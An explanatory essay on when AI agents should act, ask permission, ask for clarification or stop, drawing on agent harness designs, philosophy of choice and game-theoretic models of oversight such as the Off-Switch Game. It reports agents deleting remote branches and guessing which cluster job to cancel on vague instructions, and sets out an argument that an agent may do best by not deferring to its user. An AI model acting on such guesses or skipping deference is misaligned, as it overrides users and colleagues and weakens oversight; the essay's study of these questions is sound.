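# Asking for confirmation or clarification as the default move of AI agents

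## How an AI agent hands control back to its user

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly calling tools, which let it run commands, edit files, click through web pages, send messages or make purchases. Most agents stop at certain points and hand a decision back to the person who set the task, for instance by asking permission to run a command or asking what an instruction meant. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in production use as of April 2026 and found that in 15 of them users approve or reject individual operations while the agent works.

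Developers have generally treated asking as the safe default because they assume that an agent that stops to ask has not yet done anything. That default is now shifting. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, recent versions of the company's coding agent start interactive sessions in a mode where a separate model automatically reviews actions and blocks risky ones instead of asking the user. Whether the older assumption holds depends first on what happens in the software when an agent defers to a human.

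### The agent's loop

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour, in which a user told a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a named line of work in a code repository, and it can be local, on the user's own machine, or remote, on a server that colleagues may share. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to pick out the old ones, and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the local ones.

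The model receives the user's request, standing instructions and a description of the available tools. It replies with text, which can contain a tool call, a request in a fixed format to run a particular command. The call has no effect until the harness, the software around the model, runs the command. The harness then adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again, and the model either calls another tool or writes a message to the user. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, explains that every turn ends with such a message, which may be a follow-up question instead of a result. Control then returns to the user.

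So the agent with the branches goes through the loop at least twice, once to list them and once to delete them. The model writes the deletion as a call before the harness runs it, so the harness can hold the call until someone allows it. The agent can also pause at the end of a turn, when the model writes a message and leaves the harness with nothing to run. The harness needs a rule that catches a call in order to hold it, whether or not the model flagged the deletion as doubtful. Ending the turn with a question depends on the model, which has to identify something to ask.

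(Users can also break in uninvited, by pressing a key or typing a correction while the agent works. In that case the user takes control, and the agent has handed nothing back.)

### Forms of handing back

A permission prompt is a request to allow or deny one proposed action. In Claude Code, the harness normally starts it. The model picks the tool, as Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes, but the developer's settings determine whether the call runs at once, needs approval or fails outright. If it needs approval, execution stays paused until the user answers, however long that takes. Besides a plain yes or no, the replies that Anthropic lists for developers include changing the command before it runs and approving it along with all matching future calls. After a denial, the model receives the rejection as the result of its tool call, and it typically tries another approach or reports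 that it could not proceed.

Codex gives the model a larger part in starting the approval prompt. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* distinguishes the sandbox, an enclosed environment in which the agent may act without asking, from the approval policy, which governs when it must stop. In the usual setting for a version-controlled folder, commands can write inside the project folder but have no network access, and the repository's own records are read-only. The agent could therefore list the branches known to the repository without a prompt, but it would need approval to delete them from the server, which requires the network. On a strict reading, deleting local branches would also need approval because it alters the repository's records. OpenAI explains elsewhere that when the sandbox blocks a command, the model can request to run it outside, and the model's standing instructions include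 guidance on when to ask.

For agents that operate a screen, Google's *Computer use* describes a safety system, separate from the agent's loop, that labels a proposed click or keystroke as allowed, in need of confirmation, or blocked. If the action needs confirmation, the developer's application has to hold it until the user confirms, so the safeguard depends on the application doing this correctly.

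A clarifying question is a request for a fact or preference that the agent lacks. The model has to initiate it, because no rule in the harness can detect what the model doesn't know. In Claude Code, the model asks through a tool call that carries one to four questions, each with two to four suggested answers, and the harness pauses for it as it does for a permission prompt. A permission prompt holds back a finished command, but when the model asks a clarifying question, it may not have written a command yet because it needs the answer first. Subagents, the helpers to which the main agent delegates parts of a task, cannot use this question tool, so a subagent assigned to clean up branches would have to pick an interpretation or report back without finishing.

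Plan approval covers a whole course of action before any of it begins. In Claude Code, the user can start it by selecting plan mode, in which the model reads files, often asks clarifying questions, and then proposes a plan. The model does not edit the source files until the user approves the plan. The drawback is that a plan is less detailed than the commands that carry it out. A user could accept a plan containing the line "remove stale branches" without realising that the branches are on the server, whereas a prompt that displays the delete command would at least show the word "remote" or the server's name.

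Sometimes the agent asks the user to perform a step rather than approve it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes this kind of handover in a product that the company has since replaced with ChatGPT Work. When a task needed a login, the agent paused the whole browsing task and prompted the user to take over its virtual browser. The system captured no screenshots while the user typed the password, and after the user returned control, the agent tried to continue from where it had stopped. The model presumably recognised the login form and started the handover itself, since the agent knew the page only through screenshots. At launch, the cloud browser in ChatGPT Work had no such handover, and a task that ran into a login or a payment stopped, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*.

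Escalation passes a decision to a person after the agent or an automatic check has failed to settle it. In Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewer's first denial goes back to the model with an instruction to look for a safer path and not to work around the block. The harness stops the model and brings in the user only after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. If there is no interface for asking the user, it ends the process. The harness decides when to escalate by counting denials, without input from the model. Escalation stops the entire session, whereas a single denial stops only the denied action.

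### The user's role

How often an agent hands control back to its user is partly a design choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement. The paper distinguishes autonomy from capability and from agency, which is the capacity to form and carry out an intention and depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent with many tools that often stops for feedback has more agency and less autonomy than a background calculator that never does. On this view, seeking approval affects an agent's autonomy.

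Their scheme has five levels, and each takes its name from what the user does:

1. As an operator, the user plans the work and the agent helps on request.
2. As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any point.
3. As a consultant, the user supplies preferences and expertise while the agent does most of the planning and execution.
4. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs credentials or is about to do something consequential.
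5. As an observer, the user can read the logs and press an emergency off switch.

Feng and colleagues run one request, for a report on the economic effects of generative AI, through all five levels with the same model and tools. The step from consultant (level 3) to approver (level 4) matters most here. A level-3 agent may ask the user what the report should look like, while a level-4 agent picks a format and asks the user to confirm it, so the clarifying question becomes something close to a permission prompt. At level 3 the user also reviews the plan and can ask for changes. At level 4 the agent displays the plan for transparency and carries on, so a plan appearing on the screen doesn't mean the user has approved it.

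A product's position on this scale can change during use. A Claude Code user can switch permission modes with a keystroke and take on several of these roles in an afternoon. Automatic review also fits the scale awkwardly, because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issued the initial request, which excludes the reviewer. Under that definition, moving approvals from the user to a reviewer makes the agent more autonomous, even if the reviewer examines every action the user used to examine.

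### Four responses to a proposed step

From the agent's side there are four things it can do about a step it is considering. It can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. With the old branches, they would look like this:

| Response | What the agent does | The remote branches meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Runs the delete command and reports which branches are gone | Gone from the server |
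| Ask for permission | Shows the list and the delete command, and waits for the user to allow or deny it | Intact until the user allows the command |
| Ask for a missing fact | Asks whether "old branches" means local ones, remote ones or both, and how old is old | Intact, with no delete command ready yet |
| Refuse | States that it will not delete branches from a shared server, and stops | Intact, with no decision pending |

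Anthropic's automatic reviewer is meant to stop the agent from deleting the branches in this case, because the request was vague and the deletion would be destructive and irreversible. Claude Code's undo function would not help, since it restores edited files but does not reach remote systems. Refusing protects the branches as well as asking does, but the user then has to start again with a new instruction.

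An agent should ask for confirmation when it lacks permission and for clarification when it lacks a fact, but the two are easy to confuse because both produce a pause and a message. Another case from Anthropic's log shows a missing fact. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user had clearly authorised a cancellation, but the agent didn't know which job to cancel, and its guess could have deleted someone else's.

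An agent can know every relevant fact and still lack permission to act. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* describes how the app, which can call tools that a website offers, asks for confirmation immediately before it sends sensitive information, even if the user has already approved the site or the task. The request explains what the app will send, where and why, so only the user's approval is missing. The same can be true of the branches. Suppose the user has defined "old" as untouched for a year, and the agent has checked the date on every branch. Its list is now correct, but nobody has yet agreed to let it delete anything on the server. Anthropic's reviewer treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, however much the agent knows about the branches.

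### Asking as the null action

One way to measure an agent's effects on the world is to compare what happens when it acts with the inaction baseline, which is what would have happened had it done nothing. In the example, the old branches would still be on the server next week if the agent did nothing, so their absence is the effect of acting.

A baseline of this sort assumes that one of the agent's options, the null action, counts as doing nothing. For a robot arm, the null action might be leaving the motors off. A language model in a loop has no equally obvious null action, because the harness queries it again after each tool result until it writes a message to the user. In that message, the model could say it has stopped, refuse, or ask a question.

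Asking is a natural candidate for the default move. It leaves the server unchanged and lets the user decide whether to delete the remote branches, so the agent does not act on its own reading of a vague instruction. If the user did mean the remote branches, one word of approval is enough. Refusing also leaves the server unchanged, but it does not give the user that decision.

The harnesses also default to not acting without approval. In Anthropic's development kit, a call that needs approval fails if the developer has provided no way to ask for it. In Codex, an action does not run if its automatic review times out. In both cases, the software stops the call without asking anyone. Asking differs from this inaction baseline because it adds a message that somebody has to read.

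## Whether asking can count as doing nothing

The case for counting a question as the null action is that it keeps options open. While the old branches are still on the server, the user can keep them, delete them or go through the list by hand. Asking also leaves the decision with someone who has a claim to it. And a question is usually easy to undo. If the user replies "never mind", the repository is unchanged.

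For the branches, this is only partly true. Colleagues share the server, so the user who gave the instruction may have no right to delete some of the branches, and asking that user doesn't involve the colleagues. Options can also expire while the agent waits for an answer. Still, asking does much less that anyone could regret than running the delete command does, and most of the argument's appeal comes from that comparison.

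### What the developers tell their models

In their published guidelines for model behavior, OpenAI and Anthropic both recommend asking as a precaution but acknowledge that it has drawbacks. A 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, since replaced, told models to lean towards asking for confirmation or clarification before potentially damaging actions in three situations: when an instruction seemed to conflict with what the user otherwise wanted, when the user might have made a slip such as leaving out a "not", and when the instruction's origin was unclear, as with text pasted from a web page.

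The 2025 edition also required the model to "default to inaction" if two of OpenAI's highest-level principles conflicted. OpenAI did not specify whether asking the user a question would count as inaction. Its list of side effects suggests that a question does not quite count, because the list included generating text, which can use up the user's time and money, alongside purchases, emails and deleted files.

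For longer tasks, OpenAI wanted the model and the user to agree on a "scope of autonomy" covering which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must pause. Each scope had to have a time limit, after which the model would stop until someone confirmed a new scope. OpenAI also warned against making the scope so narrow that users confirmed everything out of habit. In case a task was interrupted, the model was supposed to back up data before an irreversible step and record what it had done and how to reverse it.

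OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the revision adds explicit guidance on supporting human oversight and correction, and makes the control of side effects a user-level principle. The 2025 edition had placed that control at root level, where neither users nor developers could override it. An explicit instruction can override a user-level principle. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Zvi Mowshowitz regretted the demotion, although he relayed an assessment from Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, that it changes little in practice, given what users could already do. By his account, the model should now also check with the user when it expects that the user might not endorse their own request on reflection, which gives it a reason to ask even when the instruction is clear.

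However, OpenAI doesn't want its models to ask about everything. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, an OpenAI explainer from before the revision, says agents are expected to fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling their effects on the world.

Anthropic's counterpart is *Claude's constitution*, in which Askell and Carlsmith require Claude to be open about declining. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, they ask Claude either to help as well as it can or to make clear where it is falling short, and they rule out quietly handing over worse work as if it were its best. Claude does not have to give its reasons for declining. An agent that deleted half the branches, had doubts about the rest and reported the clean-up as finished would break this rule, even though it did nothing to the remaining branches.

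The version that Anthropic published in January 2026 says that stopping for confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action. It also treats waiting for a human on a long task as a real drawback that Claude should try to reduce, for example by asking someone its question and doing other work in the meantime.

### Three versions of doing nothing

Researchers who design penalties for side effects found early on that an inaction baseline can be defined in more than one way. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Victoria Krakovna and colleagues compared the starting state of the world with two inaction baselines, in which the agent does nothing either from the beginning or from the current step onward.

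Suppose the agent has already deleted forty local branches, has reached twelve remote ones, and now asks whether to delete those too.

| Baseline | What happens under it | What differs if the agent asks |
|---|---|---|
| The agent was never started | All the branches survive until the user tidies them by hand or forgets about them | Forty local branches are gone, and the user has a question to answer |
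| The agent halts now | Forty branches are gone, twelve remain, and the user may take the job to be finished | The user knows about the twelve, and the work can continue |
| The agent waits silently | The same branches survive, and the user supposes the agent is still working | The user knows that the agent has stopped, and why |

Asking looks most harmless when compared with halting now, because that baseline already includes everything the agent did earlier. If an agent deleted forty branches on a guess and then asked about the other twelve, the comparison would count only the question against it. This baseline therefore suits judging a single message. A fairer way to judge the agent's overall conduct is to compare it with never having started the agent.

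Silent waiting is the most literal way of doing nothing and the worst of the three for the user. It delays them at least as long as a question would and gives them no way to end the delay. If the agent is going to stop anyway, sending a message is better than staying silent.

Asking still changes something compared with any of these baselines, because time passes while the agent waits. Some hosting services keep a test copy of a website running for every remote branch, so an hour's wait may add to a bill. A colleague may also push new work to one of the twelve branches before the user answers, and the user would then be approving the deletion of work that did not exist when the agent drew up its list. Meanwhile, the clean-up stays half done, and the local and remote branches don't match.

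Asking also takes up the user's attention, which they can't get back. And anyone who sees the question can learn from what it says. That hardly matters in a private terminal, but a question posted where the whole team reviews code could reveal the name of an unannounced project to people who weren't supposed to know.

The least visible change is that whoever asks also sets the options. In one model answer from OpenAI's 2025 edition, a user tells the assistant to book a business trip to London and gives the dates, the departure airport and the part of town for the hotel. The assistant replies with a summary to confirm, which includes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline that the user never mentioned. OpenAI presents this as good behaviour, and it probably is, since the user can see the figure and correct it. But a user who says yes has authorised a sum that the assistant proposed. Similarly,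 "Delete these twelve old branches?" assumes that the branches are old and offers no alternative, such as archiving them.

### The burden of an offered choice

Even if a question did not affect the repository, the bill or the colleagues, it would still change the user's situation. Gerald Dworkin, in *Is More Choice Better Than Less?* (1982), argued against the idea that a rational person always prefers to have more options. Deciding takes time and effort, and once people know they have a choice, failing to choose counts against them. Others can then hold them responsible for something nobody would have blamed them for before.

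David Velleman took this further in *Against the Right to Die* (1992), which concerns whether patients should have an established right to ask for death. He compares having this right to receiving a dinner invitation. Before you invite me, I am absent from your table by default, without having decided anything. Once you invite me, I can accept or decline. Even if both options are fine and I choose the better one, I can no longer be absent by default. For the patient this loss is grave, because someone who could choose to die may feel that they have to justify staying alive.

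A permission prompt does this on a small scale. Before it appeared, nobody had decided to keep the twelve remote branches. If the user denies the request, keeping them becomes the user's decision. If the user allows it and a colleague loses work, the colleague can point to the approval, though who ought to answer for the loss is a separate matter. On this view, asking cannot be the null action, because the user now has to make a choice that they didn't have to make before.

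One reply is that the user ended that state by giving the instruction. Someone who tells an agent to clean up old branches has already decided that some branches should go, and asking which ones only fills in the detail. This reply works well for the local branches, but less well for the remote ones if the user had never thought about the server.

A better reply is that if an agent about to run a delete command doesn't ask, it makes the decision itself. Velleman's host, by contrast, can refrain from inviting anyone, and then nobody decides anything. The agent's user escapes the burden of choosing only by having the agent choose for them, and few people would count that as leaving them alone.

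That reply depends on the agent really needing the step. If it could finish the task as instructed by deleting local branches, but adds "Shall I do the remote ones as well?", it resembles Velleman's host after all, because nobody had to raise the matter. The objection is therefore strong against unprompted offers but weak when the agent asks before an action it would otherwise take.

Dworkin allowed that being asked can have some value. He thought that being recognized as someone capable of making choices matters in itself, rather than having any particular choice. A user can have that recognition without answering a prompt for every command, for instance by telling the agent once never to touch the server. Such a standing instruction also removes most of the burden, since it replaces many small decisions with one.

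### Whether the agent has acted or omitted

Moral philosophers distinguish doing harm from allowing it, and many think the difference affects how wrong the conduct is. If asking were a way of not acting, any harm that followed from it would be harm the agent allowed.

Jonathan Bennett proposed in *The Act Itself* (1995) that an agent's relation to a result is negative, roughly an omission, if most of what the agent could have done at that moment would have led to the same result. By this test, a single question can be both an omission and an act. It is an omission with respect to the survival of the twelve remote branches, because almost anything the model might have written, other than the delete command, would have left them there. It is an act with respect to the user it interrupts, because most of what the model could have done next, such as reading another file, would not have interrupted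 anybody.

Delay counts as an omission, but it can still do harm. If each branch keeps a paid test server running, an agent lets the bill grow while it waits for an answer. Whether the agent is to blame depends on whether the user could reasonably have expected it to go ahead.

Stopping midway is harder to classify. Philippa Foot distinguished starting or sustaining a harmful sequence from letting one run its course. Suppose an agent turns off the rule that protects a server's branches so that it can delete the old ones, then pauses to ask. If a colleague accidentally deletes the wrong branch while the protection is off, the agent still removed the safeguard, even if the pause is described as "doing nothing". If the agent had instead been restarting a faulty service every few minutes and the service goes down when it stops to ask whether to continue, it has only withdrawn its own help. Jeff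 McMahan argued in *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* (1993) that ending one's own continuing aid generally counts as allowing the harm. An agent with a good record of its own steps would at least know, before pausing, which of these cases it was in.

Speech act theory gives a more direct reason to treat a request as an act. In *How to Do Things with Words* (1962), J. L. Austin argued that people do things by speaking, such as promising, warning, appointing and giving permission. John Searle later classed requests as directives, which are attempts to get the hearer to do something. He included questions because they are attempts to get an answer. The user's "yes" is also an act because it changes what the agent may do, which privately wanting the branches gone would not.

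Austin also described how such acts fail. If someone without the right authority goes through the motions of appointing a person, nobody has been appointed. Austin called this a misfire. A user's approval to delete a colleague's branch may misfire in the same way. The software accepts the approval and deletes the branch, but the colleague never gave permission.

The user has to read and answer the agent's prompt, and the harness treats the reply as permission, whatever went on inside the model. So the objection that a language model has no intentions, and therefore cannot really make a request, matters less here than it seems.

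### Waiting as a separate move

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models asking and doing nothing as different moves with different values. In the game, a robot that wants to serve a human is considering an action but isn't sure the human would like the result. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

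Let $U$ be the value of the action to the human, who knows it. The robot has only a belief about it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) sets out the pay-offs in the same way, with switching off worth zero by definition. Acting is then worth the average $E[U]$. If the robot waits, a perfect approver lets the action through when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative, so the result is worth $U$ or zero, whichever is larger. The robot doesn't know in advance which it will be, and it takes the average:

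$$V_{\text{wait}} = E[\max(U,0)]$$

For every possible value of $U$, the larger of $U$ and zero is at least as large as either one. The same holds on average, so waiting is never worse than acting or switching off. Waiting beats the better of those two alternatives by the smaller of $E[U^+]$ and $E[U^-]$, where $U^+$ is the gain if the action is good, $U^-$ is the size of the loss if it is bad, and each is zero otherwise. If the robot is certain that the action is good, the expected loss is zero and waiting gains nothing.

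The agent might estimate, roughly, an 80 per cent chance that the user wants the remote branches deleted, which would be worth 1 unit, and a 20 per cent chance that deleting them would be a mistake, with a loss of 10 units. Acting is then worth 0.8 − 2.0 = −1.2, and stopping is worth 0. Waiting for approval from a user who never makes mistakes is worth 0.8, because the user will approve the deletion only if it is right.

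Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state that this result requires a human who is at least somewhat rational and a robot that is uncertain about what the human wants. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also separates doing nothing, acting at once and deferring, but its robot learns the human's preferences from signals. The paper interprets any failure to defer as disabling the off switch, so doing nothing counts too. In the branch example, an agent that quietly decides to leave the server alone has also taken the decision away from the user. The paper finds that the robot never disables the switch when the human is fully rational. When the human's rationality is limited, deferring can be the robot's better choice only if the robot is uncertain.

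### Imperfect approvers

Real approvers make mistakes, and questions cost something. The next step is this text's own extension of the game. Suppose the user approves good actions with probability $g$ and bad ones with probability $b$, whatever the size of the gain or loss, and that asking costs $c$ in time and attention. A blocked action is still worth zero. Then

$$V_{\text{ask}} = g\,E[U^+] - b\,E[U^-] - c$$

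With $g = 1$, $b = 0$ and $c = 0$, this is the perfect approver again. An approver who always says yes has $g = b = 1$, which gives $E[U] - c$, or $c$ less than the value of acting. One who never answers a permission prompt has $g = b = 0$, which gives $-c$, or $c$ less than the value of stopping. In both cases, asking is strictly worse than a move the agent could have made without asking.

Here is how the branch example comes out for several approvers, if a question costs 0.05 units:

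| Approver | $g$ | $b$ | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Attentive | 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.51 |
| Hurried | 0.95 | 0.5 | −0.29 |
| Always says yes | 1 | 1 | −1.25 |
| Never answers | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |

Asking the hurried approver is much better than acting (−1.2) but still worse than stopping (0), because half of the bad deletions get through and each one does a lot of damage. With $g$ at 0.95, asking stops being worthwhile once the approver lets through more than about 36 per cent of bad actions. Measurements of how people answer prompts are needed to show where real users fall on this scale.

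A careless approver isn't always useless, though. If the agent were 95 per cent sure that the user wanted the remote branches gone, acting would be worth 0.45 and asking the hurried approver about 0.60. The agent's own judgement has already screened out most of the bad cases, so catching half of the remainder pays for the question. In general, asking beats acting when the bad outcomes that the approver blocks outweigh the good ones blocked by mistake by more than the cost of the question:

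$$(1-b)\,E[U^-] - (1-g)\,E[U^+] > c$$

Asking is better than stopping when $g\,E[U^+] - b\,E[U^-] > c$. If the approver's answers don't depend on whether the action is good, then $g = b$ and asking is never better than the best alternative, because all of its benefit comes from the approver telling good actions from bad ones.

The formula leaves out the harm of stopping partway through a task. Stopping is worth zero only if the agent hasn't started. If the agent has already switched off branch protection, or is halfway through moving a service to another server, a denial leaves the user worse off than before the task began, and the agent would have to subtract that loss too.

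The original game also gives the human no option to stay silent. The human either allows the action or switches the robot off, so anyone who builds such a system has to decide what no answer means. A machine with an ordinary off switch carries on until someone presses it, so an absent user in effect approves everything. With a permission prompt, the same user approves nothing. An inattentive person can therefore be the worst approver in the table or a nearly harmless one, depending on which design the builder chooses.

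### Asking without holding the action back

In some systems, asking doesn't by itself stop the agent from acting. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models an agent that chooses at each step to "play" or "ask", while the human simultaneously chooses to "trust" or "oversee". If the agent asks and the human oversees, the human can replace the action or shut the system down. In the other three combinations, the agent's proposed action runs.

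If the agent asks while the human trusts, the branches are deleted just as they would have been without the question. Asking works as a safeguard only if someone checks what the agent plans to do. The human also cannot override the agent when it plays. Overman and Bayati deliberately excluded this override to study what would make an agent submit to oversight voluntarily.

Their first theorem gives conditions under which the agent's preference for autonomy cannot hurt the human: if the agent benefits from switching from asking to playing at some point, the human is no worse off. The two players' incentives must share a common structure, and the human must not gain from being asked more often, apart from the results they share with the agent. They call this second condition the ask-burden assumption. It is consistent with Dworkin's worry that choosing is a burden, but it leaves out any value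 people attach to being consulted for its own sake. That may be accurate for a developer answering a thirtieth prompt in one afternoon, but it is less obviously so for a colleague whose branch is about to be deleted.

The easiest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the human one and the same reward. The theorem then becomes straightforward, as Overman and Bayati point out, since whatever benefits one benefits the other. The reward they use has three penalties:

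$$R = -\lambda\,[\text{unsafe action runs}] - c_{\text{ask}}\,[\text{agent asks}] - c_{\text{over}}\,[\text{human oversees}]$$

Each bracket equals 1 if the event inside it happens and 0 otherwise. If the players can avoid unsafe actions at all, there is a safe way of playing that uses the least oversight, and neither player can reduce it further by changing strategy alone without giving up safety. The agent's performance at its task suffers only by a bounded amount, provided that each correction lowers it only slightly. Overman and Bayati note that this bound fails if the human intervenes by shutting the system down, unless shutting down is nearly the best thing to do, so stopping can also hurt performance in their model.

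The first test of the idea used a small grid world. An agent had learned an efficient route to a goal, and lava was then placed across the route in three places. The penalty was 50 for entering lava and 0.1 for asking or overseeing. About 15 per cent of runs ended in a violation at the start of training, and this fell to zero within 2,500 rounds. The agent and the simulated human each intervened about half the time at first and settled at 28.2 per cent. The simulated human didn't know the way to the goal, and when it intervened it picked at random among actions that avoided immediate danger. An overseer can therefore be far less capable than the agent and still be useful, as long as it reliably recognises danger.

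The second experiment used 144 scenarios in which an assistant uses email, file, payment and similar tools under vague instructions. In one, a user asks the agent to give guests access to a smart lock, and the agent should check who the guests are and how long the access should last. Two language models of about 30 billion parameters learned the roles of agent and human. Always asking and never asking are both suboptimal, because questions at safe steps lower the reward and unchecked actions at risky steps can do damage.

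This supports the view that constantly asking is a policy with drawbacks, but the evidence is weaker than it may sound. The "human" is a language model, and the scenarios are set up so that a question followed by oversight always leads to a safe step. They test whether two models can learn when to coordinate, but not whether a tired person would catch the wrong guest list. Overman and Bayati leave tests with real overseers to future work.

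### What the approver cannot see

The original Off-Switch Game assumes that the human knows what the action is worth. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), by Andrew Garber and colleagues, instead lets the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. Even if the AI fully shares the human's goals and the human is perfectly rational, the AI may then do best by sometimes not deferring.

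Suppose, for example, the agent has checked that the main branch already contains everything on the twelve remote branches, so deleting them loses nothing. The user sees only a list of names and a delete command, and reasonably refuses anything that looks risky. If the agent cannot show its evidence, asking predictably blocks a deletion the user would have wanted, so an agent that cared only about the outcome would delete the branches without asking.

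Garber and colleagues find that better communication never makes the human and the AI worse off overall, but that limited communication can make the AI defer less often than it would with none. More information in the prompt may therefore improve results without making the agent more inclined to ask.

This argument is dangerous because an agent that wrongly believes it has seen something decisive would reason the same way, as would one deceived by planted text. A designer who wants the agent to ask in such cases has to make asking a rule, since the agent won't always judge that asking benefits the user most.

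### Safe mentors

In another line of theory, the agent defers to an adviser who chooses actions for it rather than only approving them. Vanessa Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) addresses environments with traps, mistakes from which an agent can never recover. An agent that learns by trial and error will eventually fall into one. Kosoy lets the agent delegate some of its choices to the adviser. She proves that it can then do nearly as well in the long run as if it had known the environment from the start, while delegating only occasionally.

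The proof assumes an adviser who avoids traps and has at least some chance of picking the best action. Delegation is then always safe, because whatever the adviser does is recoverable.

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter reach a similar position by a different argument in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their agent judges each plan by the worst case among the models of the world that it considers plausible. Such an agent has little reason to experiment, so it can defer to a mentor, either a human or an existing policy known to be safe. They show that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of deferring falls towards zero. They also show that a sufficiently pessimistic agent is very unlikely to cause a kind of event that has never happened before.

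Both theories make deferring about as close to a null action as a formal result can, by assuming a suitable person to defer to. A mentor who never steps into a trap corresponds to an approver with $b = 0$ for the mistakes that matter most. A mentor also works out what to do and does it, whereas someone answering a permission prompt only judges a command that the agent has written. A user acting as the mentor would go through the twelve remote branches, delete the old ones personally, and probably notice a colleague's unfinished work along the way. If the agent instead asks "Delete 12 branches?", the user has to decide whether to look any further.

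## Deciding whether to act, look it up, ask or stop

Ordinary users can't be relied on to guide an agent safely, because they are busy, they misread commands, and they sometimes don't know the answer. An agent therefore needs a way to judge when a question is worth the interruption. Eric Horvitz proposed a rule for this in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), well before language models could call tools.

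Horvitz's test case was LookOut, a Microsoft program that ran alongside the Outlook email client. When the user opened a message, a text classifier estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something because of it. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

### Two thresholds

Let $p$ be the probability that the user wants the action. Acting, asking and stopping each have one value if the user wants the action and another if they don't, and Horvitz's rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, given $p$. He gives the rule in general form, and the figures here are made up for the branch example.

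Suppose that deleting the remote branches is worth 10 if the user wants them gone and −40 if not, because colleagues would lose work. Asking first is worth 8 or −1, since a user who wanted the deletion has to wait for it and a user who didn't has dealt with a needless message. Stopping is worth 0 in both cases. Then

$$\text{act} = 10p - 40(1-p) = 50p - 40$$

$$\text{ask} = 8p - (1-p) = 9p - 1$$

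The agent should ask when $p$ is between about 0.11 and about 0.95, stop when it is lower, and act when it is higher. If the agent had no way to ask, it would act when $p$ is above 0.80 and stop when it is below.

An agent following an explicit instruction is rarely below the lower threshold, because the user has just said what they want. The threshold matters more for extras the user didn't ask for. Suppose the agent has finished with the branches and could also offer to delete some old release tags, and one user in twenty would want them deleted. On these figures the offer is worth −0.55, so the agent should not make it.

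The upper threshold depends heavily on whether a mistake is reversible. If an unwanted deletion costs $L$ and the other pay-offs stay the same, acting beats asking when

$$p > \frac{L-1}{L+1}$$

| What the agent would delete | Loss if unwanted ($L$) | Act without asking above |
|---|---|---|
| A local branch that one command restores | 2 | 0.33 |
| A remote branch that a colleague can upload again | 5 | 0.67 |
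| A remote branch whose contents somebody must rewrite | 40 | 0.95 |
| The only copy of a year's work | 400 | 0.995 |

If the loss is 1.25 or less, asking is never the best option, whatever the value of $p$. An agent can therefore reduce its need to ask by first making the step reversible. Backing up the twelve remote branches might reduce the loss from 40 to 5, and an agent that was 80 per cent sure could then go ahead.

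When interruptions are more disruptive, the range in which the agent should ask narrows at both ends. If the user is concentrating on something else and any question reduces their pay-off by 2 more units, the agent should ask only between 0.33 and 0.90. Horvitz also writes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is absorbed in another task, which raises the threshold for acting, and that a user in a hurry loses more when wanted help doesn't come, which lowers it.

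He also recommended doing less when unsure, as long as the smaller step is correct. If LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week and left the rest to the user. The branch agent could likewise delete the local branches, if those are not in doubt, and ask only about the server.

The pay-offs for asking assume that the user answers correctly, and asking is worth less if the user approves without looking.

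### What makes an answer valuable

Horvitz's rule treats asking as a single option with a known pay-off, which leaves open where that pay-off comes from. Decision theorists call the missing quantity the value of information. It is the average pay-off of the best action after hearing the answer, minus the pay-off of the best action without it:

$$\text{VOI} = E_{\text{answer}}\!\left[\max_a E[U(a)\mid \text{answer}]\right] - \max_a E[U(a)]$$

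Here $a$ is any available action and $U(a)$ is its utility. A question is worth asking only if this value exceeds the utility lost by asking.

If every possible answer would lead the agent to do the same thing, asking has no value, no matter how uncertain the agent is. Suppose it can't tell whether "old" means six months or a year, but nobody has touched any of the twelve branches for three years. Both definitions produce the same list, so the agent has no reason to ask which one the user meant. Asking whether the user meant the server at all could be useful, because one answer leads to deletion and the other doesn't.

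With the pay-offs above and $p = 0.8$, acting and stopping are both worth 0. A truthful answer lets the agent delete in the 80 per cent of cases where the user wants it and stop otherwise, which is worth 8. (This is also the advantage that waiting has in the Off-Switch Game.) The delay and interruption reduce this by 1.8 on average, which leaves 6.2, the value Horvitz's formula gives for asking.

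The agent is most uncertain about what the user wants at $p = 0.5$, but an answer there is worth only 5, because without one the agent would stop, and stopping is often right. Answers are worth most when the agent has little reason to prefer one action over another, so an agent that asks whenever it is uncertain about the user will ask some questions whose answers are worth little.

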